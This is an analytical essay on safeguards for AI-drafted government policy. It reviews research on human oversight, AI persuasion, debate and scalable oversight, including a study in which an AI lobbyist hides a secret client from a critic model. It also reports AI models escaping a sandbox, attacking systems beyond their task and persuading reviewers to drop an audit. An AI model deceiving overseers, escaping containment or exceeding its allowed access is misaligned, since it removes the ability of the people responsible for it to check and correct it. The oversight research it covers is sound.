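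US agencies decide for themselves whether they have "good cause" to skip the 60 days. They claimed it for 70 of the 462 major rules that GAO examined, or about 15 percent. Thirty-one of those claims cited an emergency, and most of these had an obvious basis, since 28 concerned the COVID-19 pandemic. Agencies also cited legal deadlines for 17 rules, and for four they argued that their authority to issue the rule was about to expire. A sunset clause can therefore create the urgency that lets an agency skip a cooling-off period. But agencies claimed good cause less often than they cut the wait short without claiming any exception. A clerk who refuses to put a rule into effect early would address those cases, which a strict definition of "emergency" would not affect because the agencies never claimed one.

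Requiring someone other than the proposer to approve exemptions can limit their use. California requires both the governor and two-thirds of a chamber to approve, while in some EU countries a review body can lift the hold on a contract after weighing the interests on each side. This check works best if the approver has its own source of facts. For example, a health officer who has tested the water can judge whether it is contaminated better than an official who has only read the proposer's report. The check may fail when the same party or company controls both the proposer and the approver.

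Another way is to let the emergency measure start at once but expire soon, while a permanent version, submitted at the same time, goes through the ordinary wait. The emergency measure has to last longer than the ordinary procedure. Otherwise it will need an extension, and extensions easily become routine. If the ordinary procedure takes 75 days, for example, the emergency measure could last 90. The council should also forbid renewal by emergency procedure, or the measure could be renewed repeatedly, as the national emergency over Iran is every year.

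An expiry date is an adequate safeguard only for emergency measures that people can reverse. A temporary limit on water use can end after 90 days with little harm done, but an expiry date would not have helped Beanstalk, whose money was gone within one transaction. Selling land, deleting records or dismissing staff should therefore need a second body's approval, even in an emergency.

Agencies issued 28 major rules in response to COVID-19 under good-cause claims. An annual cap on exemptions would be simpler to enforce, but one low enough to prevent abuse in a normal year would probably have blocked some of those rules.

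A more promising approach is to limit what the emergency procedure can do. Some DAOs have a guardian or security council that can pause operations or cancel an approved proposal, but can't adopt a new one. Madhwal and colleagues warn that such a group becomes a second center of power, so ordinary members should be able to review its decisions and replace it. If Beanstalk's emergency procedure had only allowed pauses, the attacker could have frozen the money but not taken it. A city could likewise let one official suspend the benefits software immediately, but require the full wait for any change that gives the software more authority. A pause can still harm families who need their payments, so it should end within days unless the city council votes to continue it.

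## When the proposer is more capable than its reviewers

A reader with plenty of time can still miss what matters in a proposal if its author understands the subject much better. Suppose the benefits office's AI system drafts a 60-page code and every council member reads all of it. Section 3 counts a lodger's income as part of the household's. The members understand the sentence, but they don't realize it will cut off 900 families, because they don't know how many claimants have lodgers or what the lodgers earn. Section 41 requires software suppliers to hold a particular security certificate, which sounds prudent, but only the current supplier has it. Section 52 ends the yearly audit of the software's decisions. The members object, but the AI system answers their objections so well that they approve it anyway.

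The council couldn't foresee the lodger problem in section 3, didn't notice that section 41 would keep other suppliers from bidding, and let the AI system talk it out of a sound objection to section 52. These failures need different remedies. A trial in one district would reveal the lodger problem within months, but not the restriction on bidding. Another reader might recognize the certificate in section 41, but would add little on the audit issue in section 52, which the members had already found.

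### Judging advice from a better forecaster

Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) warned early that governments were relying on human oversight without evidence that people could provide it. Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require and, worse, that having a person formally in charge makes it easier for officials to adopt a faulty algorithm. Green wanted agencies to show that a form of oversight works before depending on it.

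*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes a 2019 study by Green and Yiling Chen in which people made predictions about criminal defendants. Those who saw an algorithm's recommendations were more accurate than those who didn't, but significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. In another laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

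Overriding mostly good advice helps only if the reviewer can tell which parts are bad. If 95 of a code's 100 clauses are sound and a council strikes ten at random, it will probably lose nine or ten good clauses and keep at least four of the five bad ones. This comparison assumes that the council and the proposer have the same goal, as the people and the algorithm did in the prediction studies. If the proposer has a different goal, an expertly drafted clause can still be one the council should refuse.

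Human review had better results in a court task. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can issue a default judgment, but a reviewer first has to check that the filing meets a list of requirements. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people working alone did worse than an AI assistant on every requirement, but people working with the assistant did better than the assistant alone on most of them. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations on points that unassisted reviewers got right.

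Those reviewers had a fixed list and documents to check against it. A council can turn parts of its review into the same kind of task, for example by checking that every zoning district a draft mentions exists, which would have caught one of Kingsland's errors. It can't do that when judging whether a policy is a good idea. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also warns that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial tasks, so nobody has good measurements of how a real council handles a 400-page code.

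### Terms hidden in the wording

The experiment closest to section 41 used models much weaker than today's. *Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, 2024) had one AI model play a lobbyist amending bills to favor a secret client, while another played a critic trying to name the client. Its dataset, LobbyLens, matches each of 936 bills from the US Congress with four to twelve public companies the bill might affect, making 4,439 pairs.

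For each pair, the lobbyist drafted three amendments that would help the company without naming it. The critic received the amendments, a summary of the bill and descriptions of all the companies matched with that bill. It compared the companies two at a time, and the researchers turned its answers into a ranking. If the true client came first, the critic explained what had given it away, and the lobbyist used the explanation to write a new draft, up to a total of three drafts. In one example, the lobbyist worked for a company that treats heart disease, and its first draft steered research money toward cardiovascular disease. The draft that escaped detection asked for research on "regenerative medicine" for a wide range of conditions, which would still have helped the company.

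The table gives the percentage of cases in which the critic named the right company. The same model played both roles. The number after each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.1 | 28.6 | 23.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 44.9 | 33.2 | 31.2 |
| Qwen 14B | 61.1 | 42.9 | 35.8 |
| Yi 34B | 55.6 | 44.7 | 40.1 |
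| Mixtral 47B | 45.4 | 26.4 | 20.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 83.6 | 59.9 | 41.3 |

Random guessing would have been right for about 21 percent of first drafts. Within the Qwen family, larger models were better critics, but the largest also gained the most from rewriting when it acted as the lobbyist. A critic much stronger than the lobbyist sometimes did well. Qwen 72B identified the client in 85.8 percent of Qwen 7B's first drafts and 70.9 percent of its third drafts. But against Mistral 7B, the same critic's accuracy fell from 51.2 to 25.2 percent.

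Some of the decline probably comes from the extra tries, because the lobbyist could stop as soon as the critic missed. In a side test with Mixtral, the critic succeeded if the client came first or second in the ranking. Its success rate fell from 66.2 to 40.6 percent when the lobbyist received the critic's explanations, and to 46.8 percent when it didn't. This suggests a council should limit how often a proposer can resubmit a rejected clause, and shouldn't let it practice against the council's own checker. Withholding the reasons for a refusal would help less and be unfair to an honest proposer.

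Hiding the client made Qwen 72B's amendments less likely to deliver the benefits it had planned. By an automated test, the share of those benefits that the amendments would deliver fell from 96.1 percent in the first draft to 83.5 percent in the third. Ten people checked 100 of the model's simulations and mostly agreed with the automated test. They found that 90.4 percent of the first amendments would produce the intended benefit, compared with 91.0 percent by the automated score. They also considered 82.6 percent of the planned benefits substantial and 97 percent of the critic's explanations sound. When two people checked the same simulation, they agreed about three-quarters of the time.

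Dogra and colleagues didn't ask these people to find the hidden client, so we don't know whether a person would have. The critic also knew that somebody was hiding something, and had a short list that included the right answer. A council reading section 41 has neither advantage. No one seems to have published a repeat with current models, and both sides have improved since 2024, so it is unclear which would now win.

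Reviewers may not know they are reading an AI system's work. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) found a rapidly growing share of AI-written text in British and Swedish parliamentary motions, none of it disclosed.

### A persuasive defense

The council had already found section 52, so better detection wouldn't have saved the audit. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how well AI systems change political opinions, covering 76,977 UK adults, 19 models and 707 issues. People rated their agreement with a position before and after talking with a model that was trying to persuade them. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points out of 100, relative to people who had no such conversation. With an earlier version, roughly 40 percent of the effect remained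 a month later.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation with a model was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word written message, which is a reason for a council to take the proposer's defense in writing. Models were most persuasive when told to use facts and evidence rather than stories or moral appeals, but more facts also meant more errors. Under the settings estimated to be most persuasive, a model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30 percent of them were inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16 percent across the study. If a clerk needs 20 minutes to check each claim, one such conversation takes more than seven hours to check.

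The errors themselves may not persuade people. Telling a model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive. A model that makes many factual claims just seems to get more of them wrong.

A second study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled people in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The AI's opponents included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. Many of them then trained against the AI that had beaten them, but still trailed it by 4.1 points.

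The AI's persuasive advantage over coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as they did. Its replies had averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once. When it wrote about 51 words per reply and took a minute and a half to send each one, it did no better than the debaters. A council could set similar limits on a proposer's answers. This would be only a partial remedy, because the limits would also cut useful information and the proposer would still be as persuasive as a trained champion.

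These experiments put people in political conversations they might not otherwise have had. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view of universal basic income for eight weeks, but only when the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Forty percent of that group never saw the subject mentioned. The group's views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first was too small to distinguish from zero.

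This is fairly reassuring for voters, since a proposer can't make them discuss its policy. But council members have to consider the case for a proposal when they review it, so their situation is closer to the single open conversation. Still, Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it. A member who has listened to residents argue about the audit for a year would probably be harder to persuade.

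A change in opinion doesn't always lead to a change in action, such as a vote, but *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found sizable effects on behavior such as signing petitions. Switching to another company's model wouldn't necessarily help, since *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots from four developers all changed policy views more than videos of human advocates did.

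### Asking another AI system for help

A council that can't judge a proposal alone could ask a second AI system to argue against it. Researchers call it debate when two systems argue opposite sides and a less capable judge decides between them. They often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer, much as a proposer defends its own draft.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a single adviser on topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The human experiments involved 507 people in all. Judges chose between a true statement and a false one, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, there was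 no real change in accuracy, which went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

That favors giving the council a critic as well as a proposer. But the judges were right only 57.6 percent of the time, when guessing would have scored 50 percent, so they still needed much more help. The task was harder because the researchers had arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Combining several people's judgments in a weighted vote worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent.

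Debate didn't reliably help weaker AI models when they were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be chance. These results are a reason for a busy council not to let a cheap model read the debate and report the winner.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with consultancy on programming and logic problems, with AI models in every role. Debate beat consultancy in three of five model pairings, with judges accepting wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairings, the judges mostly summarized the critic's objections instead of testing them. A single independent critique gave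 most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, and a computer program either works or doesn't, which isn't true of a benefits code. Still, the result gives a council an easy first step, which is to commission one critique and insist on objections that members can verify. Members would have to take the critic's word that "Section 41 is bad for competition," but they could check in five minutes whether "only one company on the public register holds this certificate."

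Even a good critic may not keep up with a proposer that continues to improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how supervision weakens as the gap grows. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the chance of beating an opponent depends on the difference in ratings. For a supervisor whose opponent is rated *d* points higher at a particular game, the chance of success is

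1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

A supervisor 400 points behind in skill at a particular game wins about one time in eleven. That skill is not the same as general ability, so Engels and colleagues measured how each kind of supervision improved with general ability. They then estimated the best success rate for supervising a system 400 points ahead in general ability.

| Task | Supervisor's estimated success |
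|---|---|
| Judging a debate | 51.7% |
| Finding the secret killer in the party game Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding a hidden flaw planted in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping a simulated AI system from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate appears to have by far the highest success rate, but a judge choosing at random would be right half the time. Success rates also fall as the capability gap between proposer and reviewer widens. These estimates already allow for chains of supervision, in which a trusted system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Every check in the chain has to work, so a chain of four checks that each work 90 percent of the time succeeds only 66 percent of the time.

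The detailed results are less bleak. Better judges did better in debates, while better debaters gained almost nothing against them. Stronger models were more likely to produce a working flaw in code, but they were no better at hiding one. Engels and colleagues fitted simple lines to the scores of models from 2025 and earlier, so their figures for large capability gaps are rough guesses. Still, the figures suggest that the choice of task matters as much as the size of the gap. A council should prefer tasks that are easier for the checker than for the proposer.

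### Checkers that make the same mistakes

The council might use several AI checkers and trust a clause that all of them approve. Suppose each checker misses 30 percent of hidden terms. If their misses are unrelated, two checkers will both miss 9 percent, and five will all miss about one term in 400. But suppose the checkers are copies of one model, and 20 percent of hidden terms are of a kind it never recognizes, perhaps because it learned little about how certificates restrict competition. Every copy will miss those terms, so even a hundred copies together will miss at least 20 percent. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which tests AI on a task in public services, says of its own results that agreement among versions from one model family is not independent evidence.

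A checker from another developer may have different blind spots, but it is unclear how different, because developers train their models on much of the same text, and some train on the output of other companies' models. Using a different method of checking is safer. A clerk can run last year's claims through the new code and count how many families lose their benefits, which would expose the lodger problem even if every language model had read section 3 and approved it. A caseworker who knows families with lodgers could also find the problem.

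Diversity also seems to matter when checkers discuss a proposal. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar judges, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a mistaken minority corrected itself. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. Checkers should at least write down their answers before they talk.

The council can measure how often two checkers miss the same problems by planting 100 known problems in old drafts. If each checker misses 30 and their misses are unrelated, both should miss about nine of the same problems. If both miss 25 of the same problems, the second checker adds little, catching only five of the 30 that the first missed.

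### Easier to scrutinize, or just more convincing

The law professor Nicholas Caputo is more hopeful about reviewers' chances. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026), he argues that American government has faced the same dilemma since Congress created its first modern regulatory agency in 1887. Agencies need experts to govern complicated technology, but expertise makes their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to understand. The law came to require records and reasons for those decisions, but these grew so long that they added to the problem. A recent change to one number in an air pollution standard took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble.

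Caputo thinks AI could let outsiders question a record of that size with little effort, by translating the technical parts and finding the assumptions that a conclusion depends on. Caputo would require agencies to keep a file on the purpose, testing and versions of each AI system they use. An update that in effect changes a rule would need a new procedure, much as the benefits policy should name a version of its software. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their systems properly, rather than to expertise as such.

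The economist James Broughel doubts that this would improve decisions. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), he responds to a shorter essay by Caputo, arguing that Caputo assumes agencies display the reasoning they actually used. If officials decide first and find reasons afterward, AI will give them "better-looking justifications" for the same decisions without changing their incentives.

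Broughel also expects AI to make public comments on proposed rules less informative to agencies. In a Government Accountability Office survey of 52 program offices, almost all said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes. A detailed comment used to take knowledge and money to write, which suggested that the sender had something at stake and something to say. Now anyone can produce an expert-sounding comment for almost nothing. Agencies may start to discount all comments, and people with real knowledge may then stop writing. The problem predates chatbots, as New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 internet rule were fake.

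In reply, Caputo agreed that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary, but said that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to examine decisions directly. The persuasion experiments support Broughel's worry about explanations, since the most convincing explanations contained the most errors. Caputo's hope is more plausible where outsiders can test an assertion against data. Anyone with a sample of benefit claims can check the benefits office's figure for wrongful refusals. But if the office says that ending the audit will make it more efficient, an AI system can only produce another argument. Much therefore depends on whether reviewers can get the records themselves or only the proposer's account of them.

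### Which safeguards work without understanding

Two of the five safeguards take effect even if reviewers haven't read or understood the policy. A sunset clause ends the policy on a set date, and a cooling-off period delays it. The other three depend on what reviewers know about the content. Reviewers can't ask for a separate vote on a term they haven't noticed, identify the combined harm of several policies without knowing how they interact, or certify that a policy is reversible without knowing what they would have to restore.

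| Safeguard | If reviewers don't understand the policy |
|---|---|
| Sunset clause | It ends unless they renew it |
| Cooling-off period | It starts late |
| Itemized vote | The hidden term passes inside an item they like |
| Cumulative-effect review | The ledger is complete, but nobody sees the harm |
| Reversibility requirement | They may certify a policy that they can't undo |

This sorting makes cooling-off periods look better than they are. If reviewers do nothing, a sunset clause ends the policy, but a cooling-off period lets it take effect. A cooling-off period also helps less as the proposer gets better at hiding flaws. A reader with a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw each day will almost certainly find it within 60 days, but a reader with a 1 percent chance will miss it more than half the time. The council can fix the first problem by requiring a second vote at the end of the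 period, so that the policy doesn't take effect if reviewers do nothing.

More importantly, sunset clauses let reviewers judge what a policy did instead of what its text seems to mean. After two years, 900 families without benefits are much easier to notice than the sentence about lodgers was. But a capable proposer will also know the expiry date and can plan around it.

Suppose a policy is worth +3 to the city in each of its first four years and −5 in every year after that. Cutting maintenance on the emergency dispatch system could work this way, because the savings come immediately and the breakdowns later. At the renewal vote after year four, the record is +12, and the council sensibly renews the policy for another four years. The city loses 20 over those years and ends up 8 worse off. A shorter term would have limited the damage, though any review before year five would still have shown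 only gains. With two-year terms, the council would have seen the losses at the review after year six and could have ended the policy with the city still 2 ahead.

Letting members call an early vote would also help. If they notice the breakdowns during year five and stop the policy at the end of that year, the city finishes 7 ahead, provided it can still restore the maintenance. They don't have to understand the original plan to do this. They could also track early signs of trouble, such as the number of overdue repairs, though someone has to know which signs to track.

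If a policy is reviewed every four years, a proposer could improve its results just before each review, for example by clearing the backlog of claims. Reviewing the policy at random times would make this harder. With a one-in-four chance of a review each year, reviews would still happen every four years on average, but the claims office would have to keep its backlog down all the time. The expiry date should probably stay fixed, because families and suppliers need to know how long a policy will last.

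Cooling-off periods have the same weakness. A proposer can publish a long code on July 31 to take advantage of the council's lawyer being away in August. The reviewers should therefore decide when each period starts.

The safeguards that depend on understanding a proposal's content also have versions that require less understanding. A rollback drill shows whether an office can work without its software, even if nobody there knows how the software works. A fixed limit of two police databases would prevent most of the combined harm without anyone having to trace how ten databases interact, though it would also block a harmless third one. In itemized votes, the council could strike any clause that no member can explain without the proposer's help.

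That last rule wouldn't have caught section 3, because every member could have explained what the sentence about lodgers meant. It would also reject some good clauses for being complicated, and proposers will write more such clauses as they improve. For an important clause, the council could instead approve a trial in one district, with an end date and a count of the families who lose their benefits.

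## Whether the safeguards survive competition

Trials and rollback drills take time and money, and a government that skips them gets its policies sooner. Neighboring governments may then feel they have to skip them too.

Suppose two countries use AI systems to draft the rules that companies consider when deciding where to build. If both countries review the drafts carefully, each gets a result worth 3. If only one drops review, it draws companies away from the other and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both drop it, neither gains an advantage, both make more mistakes, and each gets 2. The table shows the result for one country.

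| | Other country keeps review | Other country drops review |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps review | 3 | 1 |
| Drops review | 4 | 2 |

Each country gains 1 by dropping review, whatever the other does. So both drop it and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they had before. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even if neither government is reckless or misjudges what review is worth.

A penalty larger than 1 makes keeping review the better choice for a country, whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 1.5, a country that drops review gets 2.5 instead of 3 if its rival keeps it, and 0.5 instead of 1 if its rival drops it too. But a government will weigh the penalty by its chance of being caught. If inspectors find only one violation in four, the penalty has to be more than 4.

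A treaty without a penalty doesn't change the payoffs in the table. It can still work if the countries expect to compete for years, because each can threaten to drop review permanently if the other does. A country that cheats then gains 1 each year until the other notices, and loses 1 in every year after that. A government that values each year's result at 90 percent of the previous year's would keep to the treaty even if it could cheat unnoticed for six years, but not for seven. A government that faces an election soon might value each year at only 70 percent of the one before, and it would cheat if it could do so unnoticed for two years.

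A large trading partner can also change the two rivals' choice without any agreement between them. If it admits only companies from countries that keep review, and access is worth more than 1, both countries will keep review. The European Union similarly lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose privacy protections it considers adequate, and Japan added rules for Europeans' data before the EU approved it in 2019. But the partner has to be able to tell whether review really happened, and it may have rivals of its own.

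For many policies, skipping review brings no such advantage. Few companies will choose a city because it revised its night bus routes two months before another city did. The pressure to skip review is strongest where money or people can move quickly, or where governments fear each other.

### What a wait costs when drafts keep improving

If an AI system produces a better version of a policy every month, a policy that must wait 60 days is two versions behind when it takes effect. If the city has to finish one wait before starting another, the policy will be four versions behind when its replacement takes effect.

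A policy that is two versions behind the newest one on its first day in force and four behind on its last loses little value if each version is 1 percent better than the one before. If each were twice as good, the policy would have a quarter of the newest version's value on its first day and a sixteenth on its last. Few ordinances will improve that fast, and a rival with the same wait would be just as far behind. But a government that expects rapid improvement will find a 60-day wait much harder to defend than it is now.

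Monthly revisions also conflict with the rule that any change to the text restarts the wait. If the council accepted every revision, the 60-day wait would never end and it could never adopt a policy. The council therefore has to choose one version and ignore better ones until the wait is over. A proposer could exploit this by offering an improved draft with one new clause on day 55, when the council will be reluctant to start again.

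### AI companies that slow down

There is little evidence on how governments behave when a rival ratifies AI-drafted policy faster. The best-documented case of delay under competition comes from the companies that build the AI systems, which face a similar choice when deciding whether to delay a model.

Anthropic's 2023 safety policy committed it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. By June, Quartz (2026) reported, its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, were calling for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments slow down or pause together. A critical blog post, techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, points out that Anthropic would pause only if its rivals verifiably did the same. This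 is a reasonable position for a company that expects a payoff of 1 from holding back alone, but if every company takes it, none will pause first.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the US government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Their letter described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

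Yet three weeks later OpenAI did slow down alone. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the change to an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. It also cited early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity risk.

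OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks that August. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November.

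Competition therefore didn't prevent OpenAI from delaying its models, but each delay lasted weeks, followed an incident or a failed test, and ended when OpenAI chose. OpenAI may also have lost less from the second pause than it seems. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that month that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

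Anthropic then delayed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, though no incident had forced it to. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), Amodei described the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. The company's share price rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something else in it, but they evidently didn't consider the delay a disaster.

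The two companies have been more willing to make short delays that they can end than to keep open-ended promises to stop, though two companies in one year are a small sample. A council under similar pressure would probably stick to a fixed waiting period longer than to a promise to wait until everyone is satisfied.

### Is 60 days enough?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that a company that trains a significantly more capable model be legally barred from using it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could extend the wait. The aim is to keep AI systems from building successive generations of AI faster than people can understand or control them. In the meantime, Anthropic will voluntarily wait 14 days.

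In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated how much each of these measures would slow AI down. His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Full automation of AI research comes about 2 months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work 3.5 to 5 months later |
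| Anthropic's 14-day wait | The same milestones come about 2 weeks and 4 weeks later |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |

The estimates for the waits assume that they apply to every improved model, and that the legal wait starts in January 2027. Lifland thinks the figure for the six-week delay is slightly too low. Even so, a single six-week delay appears to do less than a 14-day wait repeated with every model, because research continues during the six weeks. The delay could be expensive, as Amodei says, and still achieve little, as Lifland says. A council could make the same mistake by holding one long review of an AI system's first policy and then approving later revisions with little scrutiny.

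Critics consider even the longer wait inadequate. Lifland's group believes that making the risk very small would take years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it wants a pause in AI research and an international agreement. In September, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour, with Amodei offering to slow to 50. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the offer from 50 to 85. He assumes that the dangerous stage will take six more generations of models, which he considers optimistic, so six 14-day waits would add 12 weeks.

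Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because it might let authoritarian states build the most powerful AI first. People also disagree about how much time Anthropic could give up. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects the company to have a lead of less than a month to spend on safety when it matters most. If that is right, a 60-day wait that bound only Anthropic would put it behind its competitors.

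Others distrust the person proposing the rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial incentives drive a race to the bottom, but observes that Amodei's company is winning the race and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture," because large companies can absorb fixed costs that startups can't. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report Sacks's objection in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* and add that safety advocates also worry about smaller models. Parekh notes that Amodei's rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. That answers part of the objection, but not for a startup trying to reach the frontier.

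Sacks's point applies to governments too. A rollback drill that a federal department could easily afford could take up much of a small city's budget. Small cities could share auditors, or a state could pay for them. Exempting small governments would be simpler, but it would leave places like Kingsland, where review has already failed, without safeguards.

### When an agreement to wait may be illegal

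If a company would lose too much ground by holding back alone, the obvious solution is for rivals to hold back together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that began the debate in September, separates what a company can do alone from what needs cooperation. Anthropic could, on its own, let outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of employees, and it committed to do so. Limits on the pace of progress would need cooperation from other companies and, eventually, other countries. The evaluators matter for those agreements too, because a company can't safely keep a promise to slow down unless it can find out whether its rivals are keeping theirs.

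The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI responded favorably the same day, September 12. Six days later, four subscribers to AI services sued those three companies and Anthropic. The subscribers claim that the companies agreed to compete less, which would reduce the value of a paid subscription (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They object to rivals making the deal themselves and substituting "collective restraint for individual accountability," but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for safety rules or an antitrust exemption.

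Public statements of support on one day may not amount to an illegal agreement, and the suit doesn't establish that they did. But the threat of a suit makes cooperation riskier. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies didn't need to wait for one. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would grant them an exemption.

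Under the plaintiffs' position, companies can either delay alone, which they can sustain only briefly, or wait for a law. President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation. On September 29 the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Like the treaty without a penalty, this accord depends heavily on whether the companies can see what the others are doing.

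### How far governments resemble companies

No antitrust law stops two countries from promising each other to keep a 60-day wait, an agreement that companies can't make, according to the lawsuit. But no higher authority can punish a country that breaks the promise. Two cities in Georgia are better placed, because the state legislature can impose the same wait on both. A legal requirement is therefore the simplest remedy for cities, provided the state isn't competing with other states in the same way.

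Governments also have less reason to race than AI companies do. A stronger model can help build the next one, so a company that waits may fall further behind with every generation. A good zoning code doesn't usually make the next one easier to write, so a city that waits 60 days to adopt it loses some of its benefit for those 60 days, and most residents and companies won't move away in that time. Weapons policy is an exception, because a country may fear that a short delay will leave it permanently weaker. Policies on AI development could be another, if they determine which country gets the strongest systems.

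Finally, governments can prove that they waited more easily than companies can. Anyone can compare the date an ordinance was published with the date it took effect, whereas a company trains its models in private. However, these dates don't show whether anyone read the ordinance, so two countries could comply with a treaty on waiting periods without reviewing anything.

Amodei describes an opposing force he calls a "race to the top." Anthropic asks people it hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few people do this, he writes, rivals usually take more interest in the practice. Careful review might likewise attract companies that want predictable rules, or residents who want an honest benefits office. But hardly anyone compares how two cities review their ordinances before moving, whereas job candidates can ask about safety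 practices when they choose between offers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also objects that Anthropic encourages others to race toward more powerful AI as well as to copy its safety practices.

### Lawsuits and mistakes

Skipping review also harms a government in ways that don't depend on its rivals. In the two-country example, if lost lawsuits and repairs from careless drafting cost a government more than 1, on top of the mistakes already included in the table, it should keep review even when its neighbor doesn't.

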